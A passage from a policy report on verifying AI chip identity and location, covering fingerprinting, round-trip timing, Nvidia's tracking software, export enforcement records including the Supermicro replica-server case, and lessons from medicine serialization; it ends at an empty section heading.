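The size of the registry matters less when an inspector only needs to check whether the chip in a rack is the one on the owner's list. That check requires only the listed chip's record and a rule for how close the match must be, whereas finding out who bought a seized chip with its label removed requires searching every record. Tee and Happel tested something like the search, on a small scale. They didn't set a cut-off for the simpler check or try chips missing from the records. A decoy might well be such a chip,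 and the closest-match rule would still match it to a recorded one.

They also haven't tested whether fingerprints survive shipping, power cycles, temperature changes or years of use. Age could be a problem, since one of the properties measured in the earlier research on counting chips shifts as a chip gets older. If heavy use changed the fingerprints, the scheme would produce false alarms about the honest customers who use their chips most.

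Two other experiments in 2026 instead measured how long each processing unit takes to fetch data from a shared store of fast memory on the chip. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) compared two cards of the same model. Their average times were almost identical, at 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles, but the pattern across the units differed by about 12 cycles, against measurement noise of 0.006. A classifier told the cards apart every time. Part of the difference, though, comes from which units the maker has switched off. An L40 uses 142 of 144 units, which allows only 10,296 combinations. In a million such cards, about 97 would share each combination on average, so telling those cards apart would depend on the finer timing differences.

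Alpay and Alpay tested stability more directly. They kept one Nvidia RTX 5090, a consumer card, fully loaded for six hours and measured its pattern once a minute. It hardly changed, with a typical variation of 0.09 cycles. The method also distinguished that card perfectly from an RTX PRO 6000, but those are different products, and Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that this doesn't prove it can distinguish two chips of the same model. Six hours is also short compared with the years a chip spends in a data centre.

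Measurements that identify only a chip's model are easier to get. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses small differences in rounding errors between chip designs. This method could expose an owner who swaps in a cheaper model, but not one who swaps in another H200.

Anyone who can run a program on a chip, including a paying customer, can take its fingerprint. If the maker had recorded fingerprints at the factory, an investigator could rent time on a suspicious server and find out which sale the chip came from, without the owner's help. This would require matching to work across the whole registry, which nobody has shown yet.

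### How location verification works

A key or a fingerprint shows which chip is answering. Location verification also shows the farthest away that chip could be.

1. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its stored key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature, to be sure that the right chip answered.
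4. The server converts the round-trip time into the greatest distance that the signal could have covered.

If t is the round-trip time and v the signal's speed, the chip is no farther from the server than

r = ½ × t × v

Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, or 200 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows 100 km of distance each way.

Suppose a registry lists a chip in Johor, Malaysia, and the landmark is in neighbouring Singapore. A correctly signed reply comes back after 3 milliseconds. The signal can have travelled at most 600 km round trip, so the chip is within 300 km of Singapore. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, would take at least 38 milliseconds. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 km away, so a reply within 19 milliseconds would rule out both Hainan and the Chinese mainland.

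The 3 milliseconds include the time the chip needed to sign the number. If signing took 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 100 km, but a cautious verifier counts the full 3. Such delays enlarge the circle and never make a chip appear closer than it is.

A slow reply reveals little about a chip's location. If the reply takes 45 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,500 km away, a range that includes Shanghai, but it could also be in Johor behind a congested network. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is where it should be, but it can't show that a chip is in China.

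More landmarks narrow the area, because the chip has to be inside every circle. How small the area must be depends on the location. Hanoi is only about 130 km from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to answer a landmark in the same city within about 1.3 milliseconds, including the time to sign its reply, to show it was not in China. An ordinary data-centre network may be too slow for that.

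### How accurate the tests were

Researchers have run a rudimentary version of the technique on Nvidia H100s, according to Avellar and Grunewald. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that it had commercial uses before anyone applied it to AI security. The H100 test suggests that the technique can also work on chips too old for the signed check in Nvidia's own software.

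Alpay and Alpay published more detailed measurements from rented machines. In their first attempt, on a machine in Sofia, 30 of 48 landmarks produced usable timings and the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. The test ruled out nine wrong cities, including Sydney and New York, but not Reykjavik, which is about 3,700 km from Sofia.

The results were much better with more landmarks. For a machine with a B200, Alpay and Alpay got responses from 169 devices in RIPE Atlas, a public network of small measuring devices. They discarded one that reported an impossibly short time from far away, evidently because its registered position was wrong. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre. The nearest device measured 0.79 milliseconds, which puts the machine within 79 km of it. For a V100, an older Nvidia chip, 167 landmarks gave a result only within 270 km, because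 the nearest usable one was farther away. Both tests rejected all 11 false locations that they tried.

A radius of 79 km or even 298 km is easily precise enough to tell Malaysia from China, but the tests were easier than real enforcement would be. The wrong cities in the Sofia test were thousands of kilometres away, and the machines' operators weren't trying to deceive anyone. In the B200 test, the timed replies came from a network port on the server, and the chip did not sign them. Alpay and Alpay combine these timings with the chip's fingerprint in one certificate, but the two measurements are separate. The test therefore located the server, and its link to the chip is weaker than a signed reply would provide.

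Another delay-based service, *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), located internet addresses to within 100 km over a large part of the area it covered, mainly in the United States. Its statistical methods are meant to give the right answer even when some participants lie about their measurements. It locates an address, so it too would need a key or fingerprint to show which chip was behind that address.

Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald give a higher estimate for a full-scale system, with less than $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. At the top of that range, the servers would cost $12.50 per chip each year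 if the system covered a million chips.

### How an owner could cheat

Any of these systems has to work even when the owner wants to report a false location. Avellar and Grunewald, and Tee and Happel, describe several kinds of attack.

An owner can hide a chip's position by delaying its replies, but this doesn't make the chip look closer than it is. An owner with unusually fast connections may be able to make a distant chip look nearer. If the verifier compares reply times with what is normal on a busy public network, a fast private line could make the chip look much nearer. If the verifier assumes full fibre speed, as in the formula above, the owner needs a connection faster than fibre. Even a signal moving at the full speed of light would get only 50% farther, so the 3-millisecond reply to Singapore would still place the chip within 450 km.

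An attacker who takes control of a landmark server can falsify the timings directly. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a dense network of landmarks near high-risk countries and a registry that ties each chip to a particular site. A dense network makes each circle smaller, and a single compromised landmark would be easier to detect when its timings conflict with those of its neighbours.

An owner may also have another machine answer in the chip's place. A signature from a key that has never left the chip prevents this, as would a fingerprint that no other machine can reproduce in time. The difficulty with fingerprints is timing, because Tee and Happel's program takes 2.9 seconds while the distance calculation depends on single milliseconds. An attacker who could run the program 1% faster than the verifier expected would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide 2,900 km. To keep the error below 300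 km, the verifier would need to know the running time to within about 0.1%. Tee and Happel name faster running and simulation of the chip as open security questions. They suggest developing many fingerprinting programs, so that an attacker who has beaten one can't be sure which will come next.

### What Nvidia has built and what it has claimed

An Nvidia official first described a location feature to Reuters in December 2025, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. The software would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. It would be optional and start with Blackwell chips, while the company looked into supporting older ones. Nvidia also confirmed to Reuters that it could tell which country a chip was in, but did not confirm whether this would work against smuggling, according to Infobae's *Nvidia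 dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Nvidia's written statement at the time mentioned only the health, integrity and inventory of chips.

The resulting product, Fleet Intelligence, uses a signed check that confirms only that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration. Nvidia's technical introduction of May 2026 says operators can view their chips by "compute zones", which include groups of machines enrolled at the same physical or cloud site. It doesn't mention timing signals. The zones look like labels that someone assigns when enrolling the machines, and in that case the locations shown are reliable only if the operator reports them truthfully.

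Nvidia went further on 30 November 2026, saying that the software verifies where each chip is and that it is genuine, so that export officials can audit it, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026). The company did not say how the audits would verify location or when the requirement would take effect, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) noted. In the same announcement, Nvidia promised to keep checking customers' sites after delivery, as CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* also reported. The public record therefore supports a signed identity for Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but the only support for the claim about location is Nvidia's own statement.

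Accounts differ on how much Nvidia can see. When the software launched, Jacobs wrote in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia could see chips appearing in forbidden regions. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia as Chinese chip* reported that the company doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* quotes TechCrunch as saying that the software gives Nvidia no data directly and can't identify smuggled stock by itself. The later accounts fit the software's design better, since each customer installs the program and can inspect its code, and someone running smuggled chips has no reason to install it.

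Whether Nvidia could do more is disputed. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him they could meet the act's location requirements. They put nothing in writing, and the company didn't respond when asked, according to Infobae. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, had called the same requirements new, unproven and potentially unworkable.

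Estimating which country a running chip is in looks quite feasible when its owner cooperates, given the H100 demonstration, the European measurements and Nvidia's statement to Reuters. But nobody has publicly shown that the method works against an owner who is trying to defeat it, so the industry's objection is fair on that point.

### Chips that can't answer

A chip can answer a landmark server only when it is installed, switched on and connected. Avellar and Grunewald warn that the method provides very little information about a chip between export and installation. Smuggling typically happens in that period, according to Transformer. A chip diverted during that period never sends a first reply from its approved site.

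An owner can also switch the chip off, block the connection or refuse to run the software. A diverted chip can still be used afterwards, because Nvidia says it cannot turn chips off remotely. Location verification therefore exposes smuggling mainly through missing replies, and what officials can infer from a missing reply depends on how often honest owners' chips also fail to reply.

Attached trackers could cover part of the gap, since they work best during shipping and worst inside a data centre. A shipment might carry a tracker until the servers are running, after which replies signed with the chips' own keys could replace it. Smugglers could still divert chips between unpacking and the first signed reply, but a registry could shorten that period by setting a deadline for each chip to report.

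### Choosing a tag for a sample

The tags differ in what they follow and in how many chips a scheme has to cover before they become useful.

| Tag | What it identifies | Can it go on chips already sold? | Does it work without power? | Sample or whole stock? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed serial number | Board or server | Already there | Yes, if someone reads it on site | Inspectors can check a sample, but the registry must list every chip |
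| Electronic serial number | Board | Already there | No | Same as for the printed number |
| Attached tracker | Box or server | Yes, with access to the hardware | Yes, while its battery lasts | Sample |
| Stored key | Chip | No, though new software can use a key that is already there | No | Whole stock, since every chip of a supported model has one |
| Fingerprint | Chip | Yes, if the owner allows the measurement | No | Sample for now |

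Fingerprinting a chip after its sale measures whichever chip the owner presents, so an owner who has already sent the chip they bought to China can register a substitute.

Measuring chips at the factory avoids this, but it takes time. Each seed needs about 23 seconds of measurement if the maker repeats Tee and Happel's eight runs. One check a day for five years, with a new seed each time, would need about 1,800 seeds and nearly 12 hours of measurement per chip. For a million chips, that equals more than 1,300 chips running for a year. Weekly checks would cut the time to under two hours per chip. Daily checks on the random sample of 1,150 chips in the running example would need a total of about a year and a half of one chip's time.

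A fingerprinted sample would also be hard for smugglers to avoid. They can find a tracker by searching the box, but a chip whose fingerprint is on file looks like any other. Inspectors could send challenges to every chip in a data centre and compare only the responses from the 1,150 on file, so the owner wouldn't learn which chips those were. Smugglers could still identify the sample if the list leaked from the factory or the inspectorate.

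## Enforcement records: hidden trackers, end-use checks and staged inspections

US agents already tag a sample of AI chips, but they choose it on suspicion of smuggling. *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (The Nation Thailand, 2025) carries an August 2025 Reuters report that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in some server shipments they feared smugglers would send on to China. Reuters' sources were two people with direct knowledge of the practice and five others who work in the server supply chain. The government had not officially confirmed the practice, according to The Decoder's *U.S. authorities have reportedly embedded secret GPS trackers in shipments*.

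### Trackers in suspect shipments

The trackers went only into selected shipments already under investigation, including Dell and Supermicro servers with chips from Nvidia and AMD. The sources said that BIS typically takes part and that the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations sometimes do too. US agents have used trackers on export-controlled goods such as aircraft parts for decades, but using them on chips is fairly new (Fortune, 2025).

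Agents or someone helping them usually hid the trackers in the packaging. The supply-chain sources didn't know who installed them or where on the route. One 2024 shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the outside of the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers. The sources gave no reason for using both, but one possible reason is that a reseller who finds a tracker the size of a smartphone may stop looking for others.

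Some resellers looked for trackers, and one source had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing them from Dell and Supermicro servers. If a reseller destroys the tracker, agents lose the signal and know only that something happened. But if the reseller leaves it running in a warehouse in Malaysia, it keeps sending a lawful location while the servers travel to China, and agents who rely on the signal will wrongly record a lawful delivery.

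There are no public figures on the results of using hidden trackers. Reuters couldn't establish how often agents had used them on chips or when they started, and the Justice Department's announcement of its largest chip-smuggling case doesn't mention trackers.

### Why suspect shipments can't measure smuggling

Suppose smugglers divert 20 of the 1,000 server shipments made in a year. Agents suspect 30 shipments, 12 of which are actually headed to China. The agents put trackers in 10 of the 30 and follow four to China.

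This result helps investigators, who now have four routes and the addresses of the people along them, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many shipments were diverted. Applying the 40% rate to all 1,000 shipments gives 400 diversions, twenty times the true number. Applying it only to the 30 suspects gives 12, which is right for that group but leaves out the eight diversions that nobody suspected.

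Agents could count those eight only by tracking shipments that looked innocent. A hundred trackers placed at random among the other 970 shipments would have about a 58% chance of catching at least one of the eight, and nearly all of them would follow honest customers. An agency with few trackers and open cases to work on has little reason to place them at random.

Year-to-year changes are also weak evidence of whether smuggling is rising or falling. If agents track ten shipments a year and the number diverted falls from four to two, smuggling may have halved, the tips may have got worse, or more resellers may have learned to find the trackers.

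### End-use checks

Trackers follow goods in transit. To find out where goods ended up, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relies mostly on end-use checks, in which officials visit a foreign buyer to confirm that the declared user has the exported item and is using it as declared. BIS completed 1,840 of these checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The figure usually quoted for earlier years is about 1,500. Officials made 54 of the 1,840 checks before shipment and the rest afterwards. The total covers all controlled goods, and the report gives no separate number for AI chips.

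Export control officers, whom BIS posts to US embassies and consulates, made about 88% of the checks. There were 12 of them worldwide in June 2025 (Axios, 2025), which works out at about 135 checks each if the number stayed the same all year. Critics of chip enforcement have often pointed out that a single officer covered both Southeast Asia and Australasia, although the best-known smuggling routes run through Southeast Asia. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the number of officers abroad later rose to 25, and BIS asked Congress for money to raise it to more than 65 in fiscal year 2027. These worldwide totals don't show how many officers work in Southeast Asia.

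Monitoring AI chips properly would stretch even 65 officers. Grunewald and Aarne estimate that every million chips would require 70 site inspections a month. That is 840 a year, nearly half of all the checks BIS made in fiscal 2025. At 135 checks each, 65 officers could make about 8,800 a year, enough to cover roughly ten million chips if they inspected nothing else.

BIS asked for $450 million, up from $235 million in fiscal 2026, according to another Mondaq commentary. About $152 million of it would pay for 290 new special agents and the extra officers abroad. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, describes a request for 1,077 positions. That looks like a total and not an increase, since the GAO, the audit office of Congress, counted 585 funded positions in 2024, up from 403 in 2013, and the four groups of new enforcement staff in the request add up to 425. Export Enforcement,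 the BIS branch that investigates violations, had $87 million in fiscal 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. CNAS had earlier put the figure at about $55 million.

More money should help, though staffing isn't the only problem. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that BIS could not afford enough end-use checks, even in countries where companies were known to pass American semiconductors on to Russia.

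### How officials choose and record their checks

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) is the most detailed public account of the process. It concerns goods that might have reached Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, so it does not cover AI chips or the newest staff, but BIS uses the same procedure for other goods.

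An analyst picks a transaction that looks risky. BIS then notifies the foreign government, the company or both that a check is coming, and an officer arranges the visit with the US embassy. The officer then recommends one of three ratings. Favourable means the buyer is using the item as the licence and the rules require. Unfavourable means there are signs of diversion or another violation. Unverified means the officer couldn't complete the check, for example because the buyer refused access or nobody could find the business.

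The auditors found 676 checks related to Russia or Belarus. Officials rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. The 6% rated unfavourable is not a reliable estimate of how much of this trade was illegal. Analysts chose the transactions because they looked suspicious, which pushes the share up, and the 94 unverified checks were never completed. The 544 favourable ratings also include any sites where buyers deceived officers by staging the inspection. If staging worked at half of the sites with something to hide, another 38 bad sites were rated favourable.

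Analysts also used different criteria to decide which shipments were suspicious. Most of those interviewed didn't know about or use the BIS document that defines high-risk transactions. One looked for transactions 12 months old, while another went back up to five years. Some researched the parties' past violations, but others didn't do so consistently. They searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, using spreadsheets, and kept no record of why they picked each shipment. The delay matters a great deal for AI chips because a smuggler can move a server in weeks.

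In a parallel programme for arms, the State Department rated fewer than a third of the cases it closed in fiscal 2025 as unfavourable, according to another summary from Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. If the true figure is close to a third, it is nearly six times the share in the Russia checks. A gap that large could mean more cheating among arms buyers, better tips or a broader definition of "unfavourable", but the rates alone aren't enough to tell which.

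BIS analysts also did not always open an investigative lead after an unfavourable check or take the required steps after an unverified one. BIS had closed seven of the 290 cases it opened in the period on Russian or Belarusian exports, and the auditors note that a case generally takes four to five years. BIS agreed with four of their six recommendations.

In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his testimony as head of BIS, Kessler (2026) called the penalties of earlier years "anemic". BIS reports about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties for 2025, up from $16 million the year before. A single software company accounted for $95 million of the 2025 total. But the maximum fine is still twice the value of the illegal deal or about $374,000 per violation, which David Peters, who runs Export Enforcement, has said is too low.

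The earlier deterrence formula gives a rough idea of how effective that maximum fine is. Smuggled chips in CNAS's cases typically sold for 1.3 times the list price, so a smuggler gains at most about 30% of the chips' value and risks a fine of 200%. Smuggling then becomes unprofitable once the chance of being caught passes 13%. In a stock of a million chips, reaching that chance takes about 70 random checks for a deal of 2,000 chips but about 1,400 for a deal of 100. The estimate also assumes that smugglers who are caught pay the fine.

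### The Supermicro case

The clearest public account of an inspection going wrong comes from a criminal case in New York. In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged three people connected with the American server maker Supermicro with conspiring to divert servers to China. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The company is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three. In August it said an independent review had found that its current senior managers didn't know of the alleged scheme, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*.

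Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to that company. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for delivery to China.

The intermediary bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Prosecutors gave a specific figure for diversion only for the roughly three weeks from late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million of servers went to China. BIS's annual report conflates the two amounts by describing a conspiracy to export $2.5 billion of servers to China. At $50,000 a chip, the price implied by the order that CNAS cited, $510 million buys about 10,000 chips, the number CNAS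 thought would make a large training cluster.

Supermicro's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits as the intermediary's orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which draws on the indictment. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds. Chang also allegedly helped manage auditors' access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases to suggest that the intermediary had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. KION reported that in one instance the auditor was allegedly elsewhere, enjoying entertainment that the intermediary had paid for, while Sun supplied photographs and videos of the servers.

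The servers in the pictures were allegedly replicas. According to the indictment, the conspirators prepared for a Supermicro audit in August 2025 by placing thousands of non-working copies in warehouses where the intermediary was supposedly storing its purchases. They reused some of the copies for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Beforehand, Sun and another broker allegedly moved labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes, and surveillance cameras recorded them doing this. Sun also made false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection, according to the indictment as described in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

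On 8 October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four counts: conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. His plea makes it much more likely that the staging happened roughly as described, although the press accounts list the offences he admitted but not each act. The plea doesn't establish anything against the others. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reported that Liaw denies the charges. Chang has not appeared in court. Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, writes that the court has moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027.

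The Justice Department didn't say in its announcement what first alerted investigators or whether the December inspection fooled anyone. The officer may have left satisfied, or agents may already have known that the servers were gone and inspected anyway to see what the intermediary would show them. The second explanation is plausible because the indictment came only three months later, but the public record isn't enough to be confident in either.

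### Why a larger sample wouldn't have helped

If the $2.5 billion of servers cost about $400,000 each (eight chips at $50,000), the intermediary bought about 6,000. An auditor who picked 30 at random and read their labels would have been following standard practice. But if replicas with plausible labels had replaced all the servers, all 30 would pass, and so would all 6,000 if the auditor checked every one.

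The earlier adjustment for imperfect checks assumes that each check fails independently. If each check had a separate 5% chance of exposing a fake, 30 checks would catch the scheme 79% of the time. Staging breaks that assumption because one trick covers every item in the building, and if it fools an inspector once, it will fool them every time.

The replica servers didn't run, so an inspector could have exposed a warehouse full of them by switching on just one. If only one server in ten were fake, switching on 22 at random would give a 90% chance of finding a fake. A few such checks would therefore have been more useful here than reading any number of labels, although each takes far longer.

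Staging also depends on the owner deciding what the inspector sees. Prosecutors describe several such decisions, and each can be matched with a check that removes the owner's control over it. These matches are inferred from how the alleged scheme worked, since nobody seems to have published a trial of any of these checks against a staged site.

| What the intermediary and its allies allegedly controlled | A check that would remove that control | What the check could still miss |
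|---|---|---|
| Which servers were on show | The inspector draws serial numbers from the maker's sales records on the day | Replicas with copied labels |
| What the labels showed | The inspector has a few servers switched on and asks the chips for signed replies | Chips that leave after the visit |
| Time to prepare | The owner gets a day or two to deliver named chips to an embassy | Chips that were never on the list |
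| Evidence that the site could run the servers | The inspector confirms the lease with the landlord and the power supply with the electricity company | A real data centre with some of its chips missing |
| Who carried out the audit | Someone with no stake in the sale assigns the auditor | An auditor whom the customer wins over later |

Signed replies matter because a smuggler's next decoys could be cheap older servers with copied labels, which would switch on and look convincing. Nvidia's existing signed check would expose them if they stood in for the B200s in this case. The servers in this case also contained H100s and H200s, which the check doesn't cover, so an inspector would need a different tool for those.

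A power supply is harder to fake than paperwork. An eight-chip H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 6,000 of them need around 60 megawatts, the supply of a large data centre. A landlord or power company could confirm by phone whether the intermediary had roughly that much. A shortfall would not prove diversion, because a buyer may legitimately store servers while it waits for a building. But thousands of expensive servers still in boxes months after delivery are a reason to investigate further, especially when the buyer claims to sell computing time.

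Surprise is probably the hardest of these to arrange. BIS needs the host government's cooperation to inspect a company abroad, and it normally gives notice. CNAS's plan for short-notice deliveries avoids part of the problem because inspectors don't need to enter the site. The owner has to bring particular chips to the embassy for a bench test, away from the surroundings that could make a replica look real. An intermediary with 6,000 replicas and no real servers would fail on the first request.

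### How other cases came to light

In the Justice Department's Operation Gatekeeper, the case involving an invented brand name and "adapters" on the export papers, a person who had seen the goods gave agents the information they needed. This account comes from *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a BIS special agent's sworn statement supporting charges against Benlin Yuan, who ran an IT company in Virginia. The statement's contents are allegations.

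On 10 May 2025 agents interviewed a representative of an American logistics firm that moved freight for a Chinese company. The firm's orders gave the number, weight and size of the pallets but not their contents. The representative had watched technicians open some of the boxes, seen that everything inside carried the Nvidia name, and taken photographs. Fourteen pallets were in a New Jersey warehouse and 26 more were on the way. Two days later an undercover agent entered the warehouse and watched two men cover the Nvidia labels. BIS then removed the goods, which it valued at about $30.3 million. The recognisable parts alone contained about 1,000 chips.

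The people waiting for the goods thought the undercover agent had stolen them, and one offered $1 million to get them back. Before paying, they sent six people to inspect the goods, at least four of them employees of Yuan's company. Agents watched them open each box, confirm the contents and compare them with a list that had photographs of the altered labels. This inspection, by people with their own inventory and money at stake, was much more careful than the audits that prosecutors describe in the Supermicro case.

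According to Fox, agents looked at the export filings only after they had found the pallets, though the filings had been available since March. A New York shipping company had repeatedly declared "adapters" bound for an air freight facility near Toronto, stated that they needed no licence, and left the classification field blank. Fox writes that leaving this field blank is a known way to hide a shipment's contents. A computer search for that pattern might have alerted agents two months earlier, though it would presumably also have flagged many careless but honest exporters. The analysts whom the inspector general's auditors interviewed were searching millions of such records by hand.

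Outsiders have exposed other diversions. Reporters found the Blackwell servers in Shanghai, and the security firm Lava found the chips in China Telecom's network. Gigabyte matched the Shanghai servers to a Malaysian sale, which shows that a maker's records can help trace hardware once somebody has found it. The suspicion about Megaspeed came from comparing its import totals with what Nvidia saw at its sites. Of these methods, that comparison is the closest to what a registry would do routinely, but it works only if the inspector can tell real servers from fake ones.

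None of these cases began with a random check, but BIS doesn't choose its checks at random, so the cases aren't evidence that random checks fail.

### What the court record leaves out

Court cases provide the most detailed evidence about chip smuggling, but they are not a representative sample. A case reaches court only if somebody noticed the diversion, agents could gather evidence, and at least one defendant was within reach of law enforcement. These conditions are much easier to meet when goods pass through an American warehouse than when one foreign reseller sells them to another.

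The effect can be large. If 20 of 100 smuggling networks use American warehouses and 80 operate entirely abroad, and prosecutors catch a quarter of the first group and one in 40 of the second, they will bring five cases against the first group and two against the second. About 70% of the networks in the court papers would then work through the United States, compared with 20% of all networks. The papers would also overrepresent methods such as relabelling in New Jersey and underrepresent whatever the 78 uncaught foreign networks do.

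Prosecuted smugglers may also be less careful than others. The accounts of both cases rely on surveillance footage or long message threads, and a network that left neither would be much harder to charge. But large schemes involve more people and more money, so they probably come to light more often than small ones. If so, the court record misses a larger share of the networks than of the chips. Epoch's assumption that about a quarter of smuggling is detected reflects this kind of reasoning, and no enforcement figure confirms or refutes it.

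The enforcement totals in BIS's annual report cover all controlled goods, not just chips. In fiscal 2025, BIS investigations led to 65 convictions, and the agency detained 705 shipments and seized 232. The convictions listed for October and November 2024 involve firearms, aircraft parts, a precision grinding machine and toxins. Akin's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025) explains that a law passed in 2025 requires yearly reports to Congress on checks that involve companies on two US restriction lists. Those reports will contain little information about a newly formed intermediary that is on neither list.

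BIS could get a fairer picture of how often chips go missing by choosing a small part of its checks at random from all recorded AI chip exports. If it checked 200 sites this way and found chips missing at ten, it could say with reasonable confidence that between about 2% and 9% of sites were missing chips, which is a better estimate than anyone has now. Those visits would equal about a ninth of the checks BIS made in fiscal 2025, and most would find nothing, which is hard to justify when the agency has a backlog of tips. Officers would also have to switch the servers on, because otherwise the estimate would leave out sites that had staged their inspections.

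## Tracking records for medicines and nuclear material

No government has run a chip registry long enough to know how many companies would comply or how many alarms would be false. Medicine regulators have that experience, because makers in the United States and the European Union must put a unique serial number on each pack of prescription medicine. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has sampled declared nuclear material for decades, and has had to work out what to do about undeclared material.

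### Serial numbers on medicine packs

The US system is designed to trace packs. Under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013, a company that sells a pack also sends the buyer an electronic record with the pack's serial number. Each company keeps its own records, but the companies' computer systems have to work together so that a pack can be traced back through every sale to its maker.

The EU's Falsified Medicines Directive, adopted in 2011, aims only at catching fakes. Since February 2019, makers have uploaded each pack's number to a shared database and sealed the pack so that tampering shows. A pharmacist scans the pack before handing it over. If the number is in the database and still active, the pharmacist marks it as used, and scanning another pack with the same number then sets off an alert. Wholesalers don't have to scan packs that come straight from the maker. The European Commission's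 *Trends in the falsification of medicinal products* (2024) says the database doesn't show where packs are because it wasn't designed to.

### Deadlines that moved

The US deadlines show how long even a legal duty can take to cover a whole industry. The first date below comes from the *2022 Serialization Survey* (2022) by the Healthcare Distribution Alliance (HDA), the wholesalers' trade body. The staggered 2025 dates come from *Waivers and Exemptions Beyond the Stabilization Period* and the last date from *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act*, both published by the FDA, the US medicines regulator.

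| Date | Who had to do what |
|---|---|
| November 2018 | Makers put an identifier on every package |
| November 2023 | Original date for all companies to exchange electronic records for each package |
| November 2024 | End of a one-year grace period |
| May 2025 | End of a further exemption for makers |
| August 2025 | The same for wholesalers |
| November 2025 | The same for pharmacies with 26 or more full-time staff |
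| November 2027 | Current date for smaller pharmacies, after postponements from 2024 and 2026 |

Postponement probably slowed the companies that were already behind. RAPS (2021), a professional society for regulatory staff, reported an HDA survey in which 40% of makers were sending some serial-number data to wholesalers or planned to by the end of 2021. Another 43% planned to start by November 2023, and 16% didn't know when they would start. HDA said that an earlier FDA delay had led some companies to think they could "take their foot off the gas". But the FDA had a good reason to wait, since strict enforcement could have left patients without medicines.

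Compliance rose quickly once the deadlines were no longer postponed. In the Partnership for DSCSA Governance's *DSCSA Implementation Survey Results* (2025), the share of wholesalers that reported routinely receiving complete data from at least 80% of their suppliers rose from 4% in June 2024 to 93% in September 2025. Among pharmacies, it rose from 24% to 70%. The surveys were small, and the respondents changed between rounds. Only 26 wholesalers answered the first survey, so 4% is about one company, and only two pharmacies answered all four. Companies that had fallen behind may also have been less willing to answer.

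In every round, about four in ten pharmacies said they weren't actively assessing the accuracy of the data they received. *Most distributors met DSCSA requirements by August deadline* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that a separate HDA survey put the median accuracy of records exchanged for individual packages at 98.5%. But at an FDA meeting in September 2025, many pharmacies reported incomplete or wrong data and slow corrections from suppliers, according to Hogan Lovells' *DSCSA supply chain rules in 2026, and how upstream partners can de-risk*.

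A pharmacy is exempt from the tracking system if its owner employs 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and technicians. It doesn't have to tell the FDA that it is using the exemption, so the FDA has no list of the pharmacies using it and can't measure the gap they leave. A chip registry that exempted small owners on the same terms would have the same problem, and a smuggler could pose as 125 small buyers without filing a form to claim the exemption.

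### What false alerts did to the European system

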